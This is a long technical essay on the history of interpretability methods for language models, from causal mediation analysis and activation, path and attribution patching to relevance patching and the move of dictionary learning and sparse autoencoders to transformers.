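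The choice of prompts matters as much as the swap. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that a model uses many circuits at once on any text: some recognise English, some recognise that a name should come next, and some favour common names. These circuits are equally active on both prompts, so the swap isolates the difference between the prompts. The experiment therefore shows nothing about how the model determines that a name should come next.

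The direction of the swap matters too. Moving clean activations into the corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while moving corrupted activations into the clean run shows which are necessary for it. If two heads carry the name and either is enough on its own, the first experiment finds both and the second finds neither. If the model needs both heads together, the results are reversed.

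### Mediation and interchange

The idea came from the statistics of medical treatment. Judea Pearl described a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. To define the indirect effect, Pearl imagined a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Doctors can't observe this because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

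Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, saw that a neural network removes this obstacle, since a researcher can run the same text as often as they like. They treated neurons and attention heads as the aspirin. In their worked example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio *y* of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, as a proportional change, was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a single neuron *z* they defined

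*indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1*

*direct effect = y(man, with z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1*

The first line is activation patching, except that it measures a ratio of probabilities instead of a difference of logits. The team applied it to several sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the small version, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as swapping all of them. To check whether heads interact, the team compared the effect of swapping all heads at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by at most 11.3%.

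Vig and colleagues credited Pearl's 2001 paper for the definitions and listed earlier experiments that had changed a language model's activations. In one of these, from 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to decide how to adjust the activations. Intervening on activations was therefore an older idea, and the new element was replacing an activation with the value it would have had for a different input.

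In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used the swap for a different purpose in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) and called it an interchange intervention. They studied how BERT, Google's language model, handled inferences with negation. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance", so a simple algorithm can store the relation between two words and reverse it if the sentence contains "not". They wanted to know whether BERT stored that relation in a particular place.

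Geiger and colleagues swapped the activation at one location between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps in all. They then looked for sets of examples in which BERT's answer changed exactly when the algorithm's would. The largest set had only 98 examples, but if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. Mediation analysis measures the size of an effect, whereas this experiment compares the model's new answer with the one a hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues cited the mediation paper as a forerunner and admitted that their own method did not yet have a formal basis.

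### Causal tracing

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model keeps its facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 answers "Seattle". Instead of writing a second sentence, they added random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", enough to damage the answer. They then restored one clean activation at a time:

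*indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)*

They did this for 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, and little from attention. The team then changed the weights of one such layer to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

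Researchers who use noise don't have to write matched sentences, but their results are harder to interpret. Nanda warns that an intervention may hurt performance simply because it introduces activations unlike any the network normally produces.

Meng and colleagues presented their tracing as an application of causal mediation analysis and cited both Pearl and the 2020 paper. They would have known the 2020 paper because Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both it and theirs. Belinkov later complained that newcomers ignored five years of earlier work.

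### Patching one path

Swapping a head's output for the one it produced on another prompt affects every later component that reads it, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues solved this with path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). To test the connection from head A to head B, they gave B the output A produced on the other prompt, while every other head still received the original.

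They used it to explain how the small GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. For the second prompt they used three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They started at the output and worked backwards:

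- Name mover heads copy a name from earlier in the text to the output. Three of them had a large direct effect on the answer.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, here John) stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name.
- Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before.

The circuit included four other groups, for a total of 26 heads. The team also found backup heads that start copying the name only when someone disables the usual name movers. A researcher who disables one head and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that the head did nothing.

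Wang and colleagues wrote that path patching generalises the 2020 mediation analysis. Meng's team had already followed effects along selected paths by freezing the MLP layers to see how much of an effect went around them, and they credited Pearl's 2001 paper for the notion of a path-specific effect.

The paper came from Redwood Research, shares an author, Buck Shlegeris, with the causal scrubbing post, and cites a 2021 paper by Geiger's group. This makes it more believable that the causal scrubbing team simply forgot to cite Geiger. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, extended the technique to any set of paths and cites work on causal abstraction.

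### How the history got lost

The researchers who developed these methods knew the earlier work, but many of their readers did not. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's popular 2022 guide attributed activation patching to Meng's paper. They credit Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers with first applying the technique to neural networks. Someone who learned the subject from the guide would have dated the method two years too late and might not have known that it came from statistics.

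Nanda gives a fuller history in his post on attribution patching. He names the mediation paper as the earliest work of this kind he has seen, mentions that it builds on Pearl, and says he first encountered the method in Meng's paper. He isn't sure where the names "activation patching" and "causal tracing" came from. The guide's misattribution is careless credit rather than rediscovery, because anyone could have corrected it by reading the introduction to Meng's paper.

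The later work added a lot. Researchers moved from gender bias to factual recall and to explaining a whole behaviour, and learned to test single connections. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a software library that makes these experiments easy to run. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Mary and John paper, later led work on ACDC, a program that automatically searches for the connections that matter to a task. Tom Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a far larger model than GPT-2.

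None of this work depended on overlooking the 2020 papers. Meng's and Wang's teams cited mediation analysis and extended it, so their work was informed reuse. The newer description probably helped the method spread, because "swap one activation and see what changes" is much easier to grasp than "natural indirect effect", and that is a real benefit of reframing. But a tutorial could have used the simple description and mentioned the older one in a sentence, which would also have led readers to the earlier results on how heads combine.

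### A common formalism

By 2025, inconsistent terminology had become a problem. In their paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues observe that some researchers used "activation patching" only for swapping activations between inputs, others also used it for overwriting an activation with zeros or an average, and others used it for any transformation of an activation. They propose keeping "activation patch" as the broad term and reserving "interchange intervention" for the swap.

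Their formalism treats a network as a causal model *M* and builds the variants from that one operation. For two inputs *x* and *x′* and a component *Z*, the three effects from mediation analysis become

*total effect = M(x′) − M(x)*

*indirect effect = M(x, with Z as it is for x′) − M(x)*

*direct effect = M(x′, with Z as it is for x) − M(x)*

If the indirect effect equals the total effect, changing the input affects the output entirely through *Z*. In the two-head example, the first head's indirect effect is 2 and the total effect is 6, so that head is only a partial mediator.

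Path patching takes two steps. The first is to compute the value the receiving component would have if the sender took its value from the other input, while any components excluded from the experiment kept their original values. The second is to run the original input with the receiver fixed at that value. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the value used in the second swap comes from the first. They class the noise in causal tracing as an ablation, which damages a component instead of giving it a meaningful alternative value.

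The definitions also match, which is stronger evidence than the shared vocabulary alone. Vig's indirect effect and the standard activation patch use the same runs and the same swap, and differ only in how they score the output. The formalism is also a sign that the two communities had begun to merge, because Aryaman Arora is an author of both this paper and the 2023 paper on path patching.

### Attribution patching

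Activation patching is slow because every swap needs its own run of the model. The largest GPT-2 has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at every position of a 100-token text (a token is a word or piece of a word) would take 120,000 runs. In early 2022, while at Anthropic, Nanda worked on a shortcut called attribution patching, with help from Chris Olah and others.

Let *f(a)* be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when a chosen activation has the value *a*. Activation patching measures *f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted)*. A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

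*f(a_clean) = f(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇f(a_corrupted) + higher-order terms*

The gradient *∇f* says how fast the output changes as one nudges each number in the activation. If the higher-order terms are small, one can drop them:

*effect(a) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇f(a_corrupted)*

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Two forward passes provide the clean and corrupted activations. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap, and Nanda put the reduction in computation for the example above at about 30,000-fold.

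The shortcut is closely related to integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues had published in 2017 to explain a network's output by its input. That method adds up gradients at many points on the straight line between two values:

*f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted) = ∫₀¹ (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇f(a_corrupted + t(a_clean − a_corrupted)) dt*

This equation is exact. Geiger and colleagues show that integrated gradients can therefore reproduce an interchange intervention, though inefficiently. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point, *t* = 0, and treats it as constant along the path. Nanda called integrated gradients his favourite method of their kind, but he had not seen anyone use gradients to approximate a swap.

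According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Aaquib Syed and colleagues soon used the shortcut to find circuits automatically by scoring the connections between components, and Michael Hanna and colleagues then brought back integrated gradients to make those circuits more faithful to the model.

### Where the approximation fails

Nanda himself noted the main weakness, which is that the estimate can be very bad unless *f* is nearly a straight line between the two values. In the small GPT-2, he found that it worked well for the outputs of single attention heads but badly for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers take as input.

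One cause is saturation. Suppose that the logit difference depends on an activation through an S-shaped curve:

*f(a) = 6/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) − 3*

A swap that moves *a* from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.73, and the approximation gives 0.75. A swap from −6 to 6 changes the output by 5.97, but the approximation gives only 12 × 0.0148, or 0.18, because the curve is almost flat at −6, with a slope of 0.0148. A researcher relying on the approximation would dismiss an activation that controls nearly the whole output.

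Another cause is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the step divides a vector by its length, and the next layer reads only the first coordinate:

*f(v) = v₁/|v|*

Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero in both directions, because rescaling undoes any stretching of the vector and a tiny sideways step hardly alters the first coordinate. The approximation therefore gives a change of 0.

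Depth makes this problem worse because the gradient with respect to an early activation combines the slopes of all the layers between it and the output. One misleading slope can make the estimate wrong even if the others are accurate.

Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates and then checking them with real swaps. He argued that false alarms do little harm in such a search, while missed components are serious. Yet both failures above are misses, and checking the top candidates does not reveal a component missing from the list.

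He also proposed fixing the problem with layer normalisation by treating its divisor as a constant. In the example, the divisor is the length of (1, 0), which is 1. With the divisor fixed at 1, *f* becomes *v₁*, its gradient is (1, 0), and the estimate is (−1, 1)·(1, 0) = −1, which is correct. He used this simplification in a version of attribution patching for paths, but only suggested it for the basic method.

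### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers who explained image classifiers had been dealing with noisy gradients for years. In 2015, Sebastian Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the components that produced it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. LRP was one of the saliency methods from which Olah had wanted to distinguish mechanistic interpretability.

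Suppose that an output of 6 is the sum of 5 from one neuron and 1 from another. The first neuron then receives a relevance of 5 and the second a relevance of 1. One divides each of these among the neurons in the layer below in the same way. The total at every layer should remain 6, a property that researchers call conservation. The relevance of a component is

*Rᵢ = aᵢρᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is its activation and *ρᵢ*, the propagation coefficient, collects what it receives from the layer above. In a purely linear network, under the simplest rule, *ρ* is just the gradient. The two differ where the network is not linear, because there the gradient can break conservation and LRP uses special rules instead.

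Three of these rules matter for language models:

- For layer normalisation, one treats the divisor as a constant.
- For GELU, a common activation function that multiplies *x* by a factor *Φ(x)* between 0 and 1, one treats *Φ(x)* as a constant.
- Where a network multiplies two signals, one halves the result. For a product *uv*, multiplying each input by its gradient gives *uv* twice, so the total would otherwise double.

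### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put the two lines of work together. Their relevance patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but uses the propagation coefficient in place of the gradient:

*effect(a) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted)·ρ(a_corrupted)*

It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They tested both approximations on eight models with 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which they swapped the two names. They calculated the correlation between each set of estimates and the results of real activation patching, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, the first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for relevance patching, rounded to two decimal places.

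| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
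| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gap was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 and relevance patching had one of 0.956. The two were usually close for attention outputs, which fits Nanda's early finding that attribution patching suits single heads.

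The results were weakest on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where relevance patching reached only 0.55 to 0.62 and so accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the true effects. Seven billion parameters is small by current standards, so the table gives little reason to trust either approximation on a leading model without checking it against real swaps. The test also covered only one task, and it compared relevance patching with plain attribution patching rather than AtP*, a more reliable version that Nanda and colleagues had published in 2024.

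In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They searched for circuits with 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful to the model as those from integrated gradients, and it used less computation because integrated gradients needed ten steps for each estimate. However, someone has to choose suitable rules for relevance patching on each new type of network, while gradients work on all of them.

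### How late the correction was

Alignment researchers overlooked the solution for about a year, rather than the full ten years from 2015 to 2025, because the literature didn't contain the complete recipe for GPT-2 until 2024. Ameen Ali and colleagues published the rule for layer normalisation in 2022, and the rule for activation functions such as GELU comes from a 2024 paper by Rezaei Jafari and others on a different architecture, Mamba. The halving rule comes from 2019 work on older recurrent networks, but the GPT-2 models don't need it. Someone who knew LRP well might have worked out the activation rule sooner, as it follows the same principle as the one for layer normalisation.

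Nanda suggested the same simplification as that 2022 rule. He did his project in February and March of 2022, and the paper by Ali and colleagues appeared at that year's ICML. His post discusses several gradient-based methods but not LRP, and he justified the idea by the geometry of normalisation, whereas Ali and colleagues derived theirs from conservation. This looks like an independent discovery, though a small one, and the work was so close in time that he could not have been expected to know of their paper when he began.

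The independence seems to have gained little. Nanda's version remained a suggestion in a long post, while the LRP researchers had made theirs part of a system that also covered other components. Attribution patching needed that system, because holding the normalisation constant does not address saturation in the MLP layers.

People who knew both literatures made the correction. Oliver Eberle had helped write the 2022 and 2024 papers on propagation rules, and Nanda co-wrote the paper on relevance patching. Rezaei Jafari did the first experiments during MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. It is unclear how much harm the delay did, because researchers who followed Nanda's advice would have caught the false alarms, and nobody has counted the components they missed.

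## Dictionary learning: how an old method reached language models

Patching can show that an activation matters, but to learn what it represents, a researcher has to break it into parts. Dictionary learning does this by finding a set of directions such that each data point is approximately a sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists and engineers had used the method for some 25 years before anyone tried it on a transformer. The people who brought it to language models said where it came from, which makes it one of the clearest cases of informed reuse, even though the long gap makes it look like reinvention.

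### The problem

Suppose that someone has recorded *n* activations, each a vector of *d* numbers. They want *m* directions, with *m* larger than *d*, that can rebuild every activation using at most *k* of them at a time. For activation *j*, this means

*hⱼ ≈ a₁ⱼv₁ + a₂ⱼv₂ + … + aₘⱼvₘ, with at most k of the strengths a nonzero*

This is the same sum as in superposition, except that here one knows only the left side and has to find both the directions and the strengths. The usual aim is to make the total squared error as small as possible while keeping every direction at length 1:

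*Σⱼ |hⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ|²*

The set of directions is called the dictionary. Even with the right dictionary, finding the best strengths is hard. With 4,096 directions and *k* = 20, there are more than 10⁵³ possible combinations of directions for each activation. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and practical methods find approximate answers.

### Searching and updating

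Classical methods go back and forth between the strengths and the directions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, describe a well-known combination of two algorithms. Matching pursuit, from 1993, finds the strengths for one activation while the directions stay fixed:

1. Start with a remainder *r* equal to the activation.
2. Take the dot product of *r* with every direction, and choose the direction that gives the largest.
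3. Record that dot product as the direction's strength and subtract its share: *r ← r − (r·v)v*.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after choosing *k* directions.

K-SVD, from 2006, then improves the directions one at a time:

1. Take all the activations that use the direction.
2. Subtract what the other directions contribute to each of them.
3. Replace the direction with the one that best fits the leftovers (their first singular vector), and adjust its strengths to match.

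For example, suppose two activations use the direction (1, 0), and their leftovers are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both leftovers lie along (0.89, 0.45), so this becomes the new direction, with strengths of 2.24 and 4.47. After updating the whole dictionary, the algorithm runs matching pursuit again, and it repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

### The one-step encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single calculation. Its encoder has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each direction, and computes all the strengths at once:

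*cᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)*

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary:

*ĥ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ*

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

*|h − ĥ|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)*

The second term penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero but also makes the remaining ones too small. If the right strength is 2 and *α* is 1, the loss for that direction is *(c − 2)² + c*, which is smallest at *c* = 1.5. A later design called TopK avoids this by keeping the *k* largest strengths, setting the rest to zero, and dropping the penalty.

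The three arrows that illustrated superposition, 120 degrees apart with dot products of −½, also show what the single calculation gives up. Take the activation

*h = 3v₁ + 2v₂*

Its dot products with the three arrows are 2, 0.5 and −2.5. An encoder that uses the arrows themselves as its weights, with *b* = 0, therefore returns strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0. It picks the right two arrows but gives the second a quarter of its true strength. Matching pursuit takes the first arrow at strength 2, which leaves *v₁ + 2v₂*. The dot products are now 0, 1.5 and −1.5, so it takes the second arrow at strength 1.5. These strengths are closer to the true ones, and a common refinement that recalculates the strengths of all the chosen arrows together gets exactly 3 and 2.

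Training can find better encoder weights than the arrows themselves, but no weights are right for every pair. To read the strength of *v₁* correctly whichever other arrow is active, the encoder would need

*w₁·v₁ = 1, w₁·v₂ = 0, w₁·v₃ = 0*

The three arrows add up to zero, so these three dot products must add up to zero too, and they add up to 1.

The difficulty is milder in a space of several thousand dimensions, where directions can overlap much less, but it remains because related features may have similar directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one-step encoders tend to learn dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions. On images of handwritten digits, with ten directions allowed per image, the four standard designs stopped improving as the dictionary grew, while an autoencoder that ran matching pursuit in its encoder kept improving.

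### From the visual cortex to BERT

Dictionary learning of this kind began in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild any small patch of a natural image from a few elements. The elements they found resembled the short, oriented edges that many cells in the visual cortex respond to. They took this as a sign that the brain might use a similar code. Engineers later used the method to restore damaged images and speed up medical scans.

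The quick encoder has a long history too. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network to approximate, in a fixed number of steps, the output of a slow iterative solver. A year later Adam Coates and Andrew Ng described a sparse autoencoder with the same kind of penalty on its feature strengths. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for using such autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, early versions trained directly on images learned features such as edges. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published the TopK design in 2013.

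NLP researchers began applying dictionary learning to word embeddings in the middle of that decade. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues did so in 2015, and Arora's group used it in its work on word senses. In one such decomposition, the vector for "apple" was

*apple = 0.09 dessert + 0.11 organism + 0.16 fruit + 0.22 mobile and IT + 0.42 other*

In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose. Saphra and Wiegreffe had good reason to call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP interpretability.

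*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from word embeddings to the vectors inside a transformer, which represent a word differently depending on the sentence. Olshausen and LeCun were co-authors. The team cited Faruqui and Arora, and proposed that the vectors inside BERT were also sparse sums of basic elements. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers so that they could see in which layer each element appeared.

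One direction responded to the word "left". In the input layer it didn't distinguish between the word's senses, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier that used only the strength of this direction distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5, where 100 is perfect. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3. Among the less expected directions, one responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", and another to any text that repeated itself.

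### Alignment researchers take it up

In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can learn to use superposition when features are rare. It suggested dictionary learning as one way to recover the features. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this at Conjecture, an AI safety company. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. It recovered the directions almost completely, which slightly surprised them.

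The method did much worse on the activations of a real six-layer language model, where dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The team guessed, with many caveats, that this 256-dimensional model held more than 100,000 features. If so, they feared that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted giving the number because many readers took it too seriously, and he strongly suspected the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

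Training sparse autoencoders turned out to take a manageable amount of compute, at least for small models. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported work supervised by Sharkey in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained autoencoders on activations from the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. Training each autoencoder on between 5 and 50 million activations took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

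To check whether the directions were meaningful, the team had GPT-4 describe each one from examples of text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the direction would activate on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real strengths. In the early layers, the dictionary scored far better than directions from two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied between directions, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary. Some directions were very specific, such as one that responded only to apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

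Anthropic published its own results in October 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, making dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096, whose directions included ones for Arabic script and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text). More training data made the directions look sharper and easier to interpret. Some directions stopped responding to anything during training, so the researchers reset them towards activations that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

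In 2024, less than two years after the work on artificial data, researchers trained much larger dictionaries on models that millions of people used. Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained its own on GPT-4. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) summarises both projects. Anthropic estimated that orders of magnitude more features probably remained in Claude, and OpenAI found that larger models needed more features for the same accuracy.

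### What they knew

Hardly any of this was rediscovery. Anthropic's 2023 paper named the method in its title, which ends "Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning". In it, Bricken and colleagues wrote that their decomposition was not new and that the problem was mathematically identical to the classic dictionary learning problem. They credited Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun in their related-work section, and had tried several classical methods before settling on the autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues called the problem well known, cited Olshausen and Field, and described their approach as similar to Yun's.

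Conjecture's report has the least complete coverage of earlier work of the three. It cites sparse coding research going back to 1996. The researchers' surprise that so simple a method worked could suggest that they had independently rediscovered an old result, but they also cited a textbook proof that minimising this kind of penalty can recover the true directions. The report doesn't mention the work on word embeddings or BERT, though, as with causal scrubbing, the omission doesn't prove that the researchers were unaware of it.

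Yun's team had found readable directions in the residual stream, the output of whole layers. Sharkey's team looked in the MLP layers, where Cunningham's team later had only mixed success with the same method. If Sharkey's team didn't know about Yun's paper, they may have missed a reason to start with the residual stream.

The teams weren't isolated either. Trenton Bricken commented on a draft of the Conjecture report and later replicated its result on artificial data, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. Sharkey later estimated that his report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He had a stake in the answer, but the claim is modest, and it suggests that others would soon have tried the same method,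 which was already available and which superposition had given people a reason to use.

Researchers kept borrowing openly as the method developed. OpenAI's autoencoders used Makhzani and Frey's TopK design. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) took a remedy for undersized strengths from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. They replaced the penalty on each strength *c* with *cᵖ*, and lowered *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1, the penalty on a strength of 4 is four times the penalty on a strength of 1. At *p* = 0.2, it is only 1.3 times as large, so the penalty shrinks large strengths less but still pushes small ones to zero. With this change, a standard autoencoder did about as well as a design that needed more compute.

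### What the new framing added

Yun's team already had the central idea, and even used the phrase "linear superposition" in their title, but they had no reason to want a very large dictionary. They presented theirs as a visualisation tool to supplement probing, and a collection of interesting examples is enough for that purpose. They wrote that such a dictionary would typically have more directions than dimensions, although Bricken and colleagues later described the one Yun's team learned as having fewer.

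The superposition hypothesis made the size of the dictionary important. If a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, a small dictionary must leave most of them out or mix them together. Interference between features also explained why the sums should be sparse. Alignment researchers had another reason to want all the features rather than a few hundred well-chosen examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention the hope of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would help guarantee that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

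The same framing directed attention to alternatives, and Anthropic tried the most obvious one, which was to build a network without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This did remove superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. The team explained why with a network that has a single neuron, either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right word:

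- If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain about A and guesses among three words otherwise. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. Casper had praised research on entanglement for producing networks easier to interpret from the start. This argument suggests that such methods have a limit in language models, and it left dictionary learning on an already trained model as the most promising option.

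### Encoder, computers and money

Many accounts credit the one-step encoder with the scale-up, which is fair when the comparison is with K-SVD. Valentin and colleagues, who have since scaled K-SVD to millions of samples, report that earlier implementations handled only tens of thousands of samples, with hundreds of dimensions. Mudide and colleagues also dismissed the classical methods as impossible to scale to large language models.

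Yun and colleagues used a classical alternative to K-SVD. They found the strengths with FISTA, a 2009 solver that improves them all together over many small steps, and updated the dictionary after every batch of 200 vectors. Although FISTA is slow, they ran 200,000 batches, or 40 million vectors counting any repeats, in about two days on one consumer graphics card. Cunningham's team used about as many activations two years later.

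The encoder greatly reduced the computation needed. FISTA multiplies by the whole dictionary twice in each step, and Yun's team found that it usually needed up to 300 steps. That is up to 600 multiplications, while an autoencoder's encoder needs one. At the speed Yun's team achieved, Anthropic's 8 billion activations would have taken about 400 days on the same card. A large company could have divided that among a hundred cards and finished within a week, but a bigger dictionary would have taken longer, and with tens of millions of directions the slow solver would have been a serious obstacle.

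Bricken and colleagues also preferred the encoder because they worried that a powerful solver might find features in the activations that the model itself can't use. A transformer layer reads its input with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off, much as the encoder does, so a feature that only a long search can recover may play no part in the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists and engineers who wanted the best reconstruction had little reason to worry about this. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a deep model can refine what it reads over many layers.

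Even with the encoder, the largest dictionaries required a lot of computation. Mudide and colleagues point out that an autoencoder must compare every activation with every direction, although it uses only a few of them. They divided the dictionary among several small autoencoders and trained a router to send each activation to one of them. On the small GPT-2, this method often matched the accuracy of an ordinary autoencoder with about a tenth of the computation.

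Money and access mattered at least as much by 2024. Only Anthropic could record the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, and only OpenAI could record those of GPT-4. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff work on the topic. Better models also made the results more interesting, since there is more to find in a system that can write programs than in one that only fills in missing words.

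Resources don't explain everything. Two of Yun's co-authors were at Facebook, which had plenty of computers, and one of them was LeCun, who had helped invent fast encoders for this problem. They had the method, the expertise and probably the means to go much further in 2021, but they did not build the enormous dictionaries that Anthropic built three years later. They probably had no reason to, though ChatGPT came out in the meantime and made language models a far more attractive subject, so it is hard to be sure.

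The framing therefore probably started the scale-up, while large budgets and encoders that needed less compute determined how far it went. Restating an old idea helped, and this benefit did not depend on being unaware of the earlier work. The people who proposed dictionary learning as an answer to superposition had already discussed the connections to sparse coding and compressed sensing at length in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

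## Dictionary learning: what the older theory already said, and what the scaled method delivered

The researchers who brought dictionary learning to language models cited the older literature and borrowed its method, but they were slower to use what it said about several ways the method goes wrong. The main fixes came between one and four years after Conjecture's first experiments in December 2022. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun comparing sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools, and the autoencoders often performed worse. The method's known limits explain some of these results, but probably not the most damaging ones.

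### Strengths that come out too small

Early autoencoders for language models mostly used an L1 penalty, *α* times the sum of the strengths, which makes the strengths too small. If a direction overlaps with no others, its strength falls by *α/2*, or to zero if the true strength is smaller than that. Every strength that stays above zero loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With *α* = 1, a strength of 0.6 drops to 0.1, a loss of five sixths.

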